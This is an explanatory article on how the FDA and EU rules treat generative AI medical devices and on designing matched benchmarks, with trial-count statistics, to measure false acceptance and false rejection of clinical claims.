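On 18 August 2026, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Comments closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, clinicians and companies sent hundreds. According to the agency's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so it creates no requirements.

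One idea in the paper is to assess a device somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. The developer would first test it on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical conditions. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the test would cover the final product as people will use it, rather than the foundation model, the general-purpose language model inside it. This is sensible because a search tool, prompt or filter can change both kinds of error.

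Digital Health Insights adds that the clinical stage could range from a review of past cases to a full shadow deployment, in which a tool runs on real cases without influencing care. The FDA also suggests repeating benchmarks after a product goes on sale, because patients, data and the underlying model can all change.

Under its discussion paper, the FDA would scale the evidence required to the risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency would judge risk by how strongly a tool directs or takes action and by the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. Those consequences could include the effects of both false acceptance and false rejection, but a developer would have to estimate each separately.

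### What the European Union requires

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, most software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions falls into class IIa or higher. The class rises with the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Before selling such software, a manufacturer needs clinical evidence and an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved. Older products that already had certificates have until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, to comply fully if they meet certain conditions.

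The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including medical software that needs a notified body's assessment. Developers must test such a system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance and state its accuracy in the instructions. They must also design it so that the people who oversee it can remain aware of automation bias.

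The Act, as passed in 2024, applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A developer planning a launch should check which date is in force.

Neither the FDA's January guidance nor these two EU laws specifies a test of whether a model can tell impossible claims from improbable ones. But the EU rules require the developer to choose metrics that suit the system's purpose, and these could include such a test. If a tool summarises patients' records, for example, a notified body could reasonably ask why the manufacturer had not measured how often the tool repeats a contradiction.

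### A test with matched claims

A sufficient test must include impossible claims, rare but true claims, and ordinary claims, matched so that a model can't score well by judging how familiar the words are. One way to match them is to pair the same claims with different patient records.

| Record | "A test shows that she is pregnant" | "A scan shows that her uterus is enlarged" |
| --- | --- | --- |
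| No previous operations | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Hysterectomy in 2019 | Rare but possible | Impossible |

Each claim and each record appears twice. If the model accepts the word "pregnant" more readily than "enlarged" regardless of the record, the difference will also appear in the row without operations, and the researchers can subtract it. This leaves the effect of combining a particular claim with a particular record.

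The words could still differ in how closely they relate to the operation, because "uterus" is more closely related to "hysterectomy" than "pregnant" is. Across the whole test, impossible and rare claims should therefore contain equally common words and be equally related to their records. Researchers could count how often each word appears in a large collection of text and ask people to rate how closely each claim relates to its record, as in the experiments on sentences. Both the impossible claims and the rare true ones should include some that fit the topic well and some that fit it badly.

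Tests must score how the model responds as well as whether it notices something odd. If a scan shows an enlarged uterus in a woman whose record lists a hysterectomy, a good response is to ask whether the scan and the record belong to the same woman. If a woman with that history is reported to be pregnant, the model may mention the hysterectomy, but it should also advise an urgent examination, because the pregnancy may be outside the uterus. A model that replied only "this contradicts the record" in both cases would be right about the scan but would put the pregnant woman in danger.

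Invented entities need their own test group, and each should be paired with a real entity whose name is equally strange. For example, the invented "cardiac spiral sign" could be paired with the real scimitar sign. Researchers should keep the questions private and replace the invented names regularly, because a name soon stops being a fair test once it is published.

Doctors should check every item before the test begins, because about a third of Bedi and colleagues' altered exam questions were unusable. Other doctors should then take the test without seeing the intended answers. Their answers would show which errors only models make and might reveal claims that the researchers wrongly considered impossible.

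Some published test sets contain parts of this design. Mo and colleagues matched invented drug names with real ones, and Zhu and colleagues included sound questions alongside false premises. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a balanced set of 260 prompts, 131 of which had made GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 hallucinate. The set is balanced by the number of prompts of each kind, not by how familiar the claims are. Its seven error categories include false medical facts, fabricated references and distorted context, but none is specifically for dismissing a rare truth.

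### Reporting the results

A report on such a test should give the rates of false acceptance and false rejection separately. On a test with 500 impossible claims and 500 rare but true ones, a system that rejects every claim and a system that accepts every claim would both score 50%, but they would harm different patients. The error rate on ordinary claims also matters because they are by far the most common in a clinic.

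Clinicians should grade the severity of each error, much as Allaf and Ozcan did for orthodontics. The graders should come from outside the research team and not know which system produced each answer. They also need to grade omissions, such as a rare drug reaction missing from a summary.

Researchers should test the complete system, including its search tool, its filters and how it displays warnings. Tests of a patient-facing system should also include real users. In Bean and colleagues' study, people using the models did far worse than the models did alone, which testing only the models would not have shown.

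### How many trials are enough

A perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If a system fails with probability *p* on each claim, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

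With no failures in 300 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a hospital's system that received 1,000 impossible claims a year might accept about ten of them. The researchers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and more if any failures occurred.

| Failures | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
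| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 47,500 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 63,000 |
| 5 | about 1,050 | about 105,000 |

These numbers apply to each kind of error separately, so showing that false acceptance and false rejection are each below 1% takes at least 300 impossible claims and 300 rare but true ones. Researchers have to fix the number of trials in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding trials until the result looks good.

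The trials also have to be independent, and repeating a question doesn't make them so. Suppose that the researchers ask 300 claims 100 times each, and that the results of two repeats of the same claim have a correlation of 0.5. By a standard approximation, the 30,000 answers are worth only

$$\frac{30{,}000}{1 + (100 - 1) \times 0.5} \approx 594$$

independent ones. Swapping the patient's name or age in a template has a similar problem, since a model that fails on one version will probably fail on most of the others.

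Writing 30,000 different claims would be expensive, and checking them would take doctors 1,000 hours even at two minutes each. It is more realistic to test the system on about a thousand carefully matched claims before launch, which is enough to detect frequent failures, and then look for rarer ones in a shadow deployment. The real cases there would also include kinds of error that the test writers hadn't thought of. But doctors would have to review some of the cases in which the system raised no warning, or they would find only the errors it had already caught.

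These bounds apply only to the system the researchers tested. The failure rate may change if the developer replaces the language model, changes the prompt or adds new documents to the search, and the reported results for GPT-5 on invented details suggest that an update can raise it. The hospital should therefore repeat the test after every substantial update, using some new claims in case the developer has trained the model on the old ones.

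A hospital can test an updated model only if it knows about the update, and the company that sells a medical tool often does not control the language model inside it. Covington notes that the FDA has asked for ideas on how device makers could detect and respond to changes to that model, including contracts and technical controls. A hospital can already ask for a contract that guarantees notice of an update and time to test it before it goes live.
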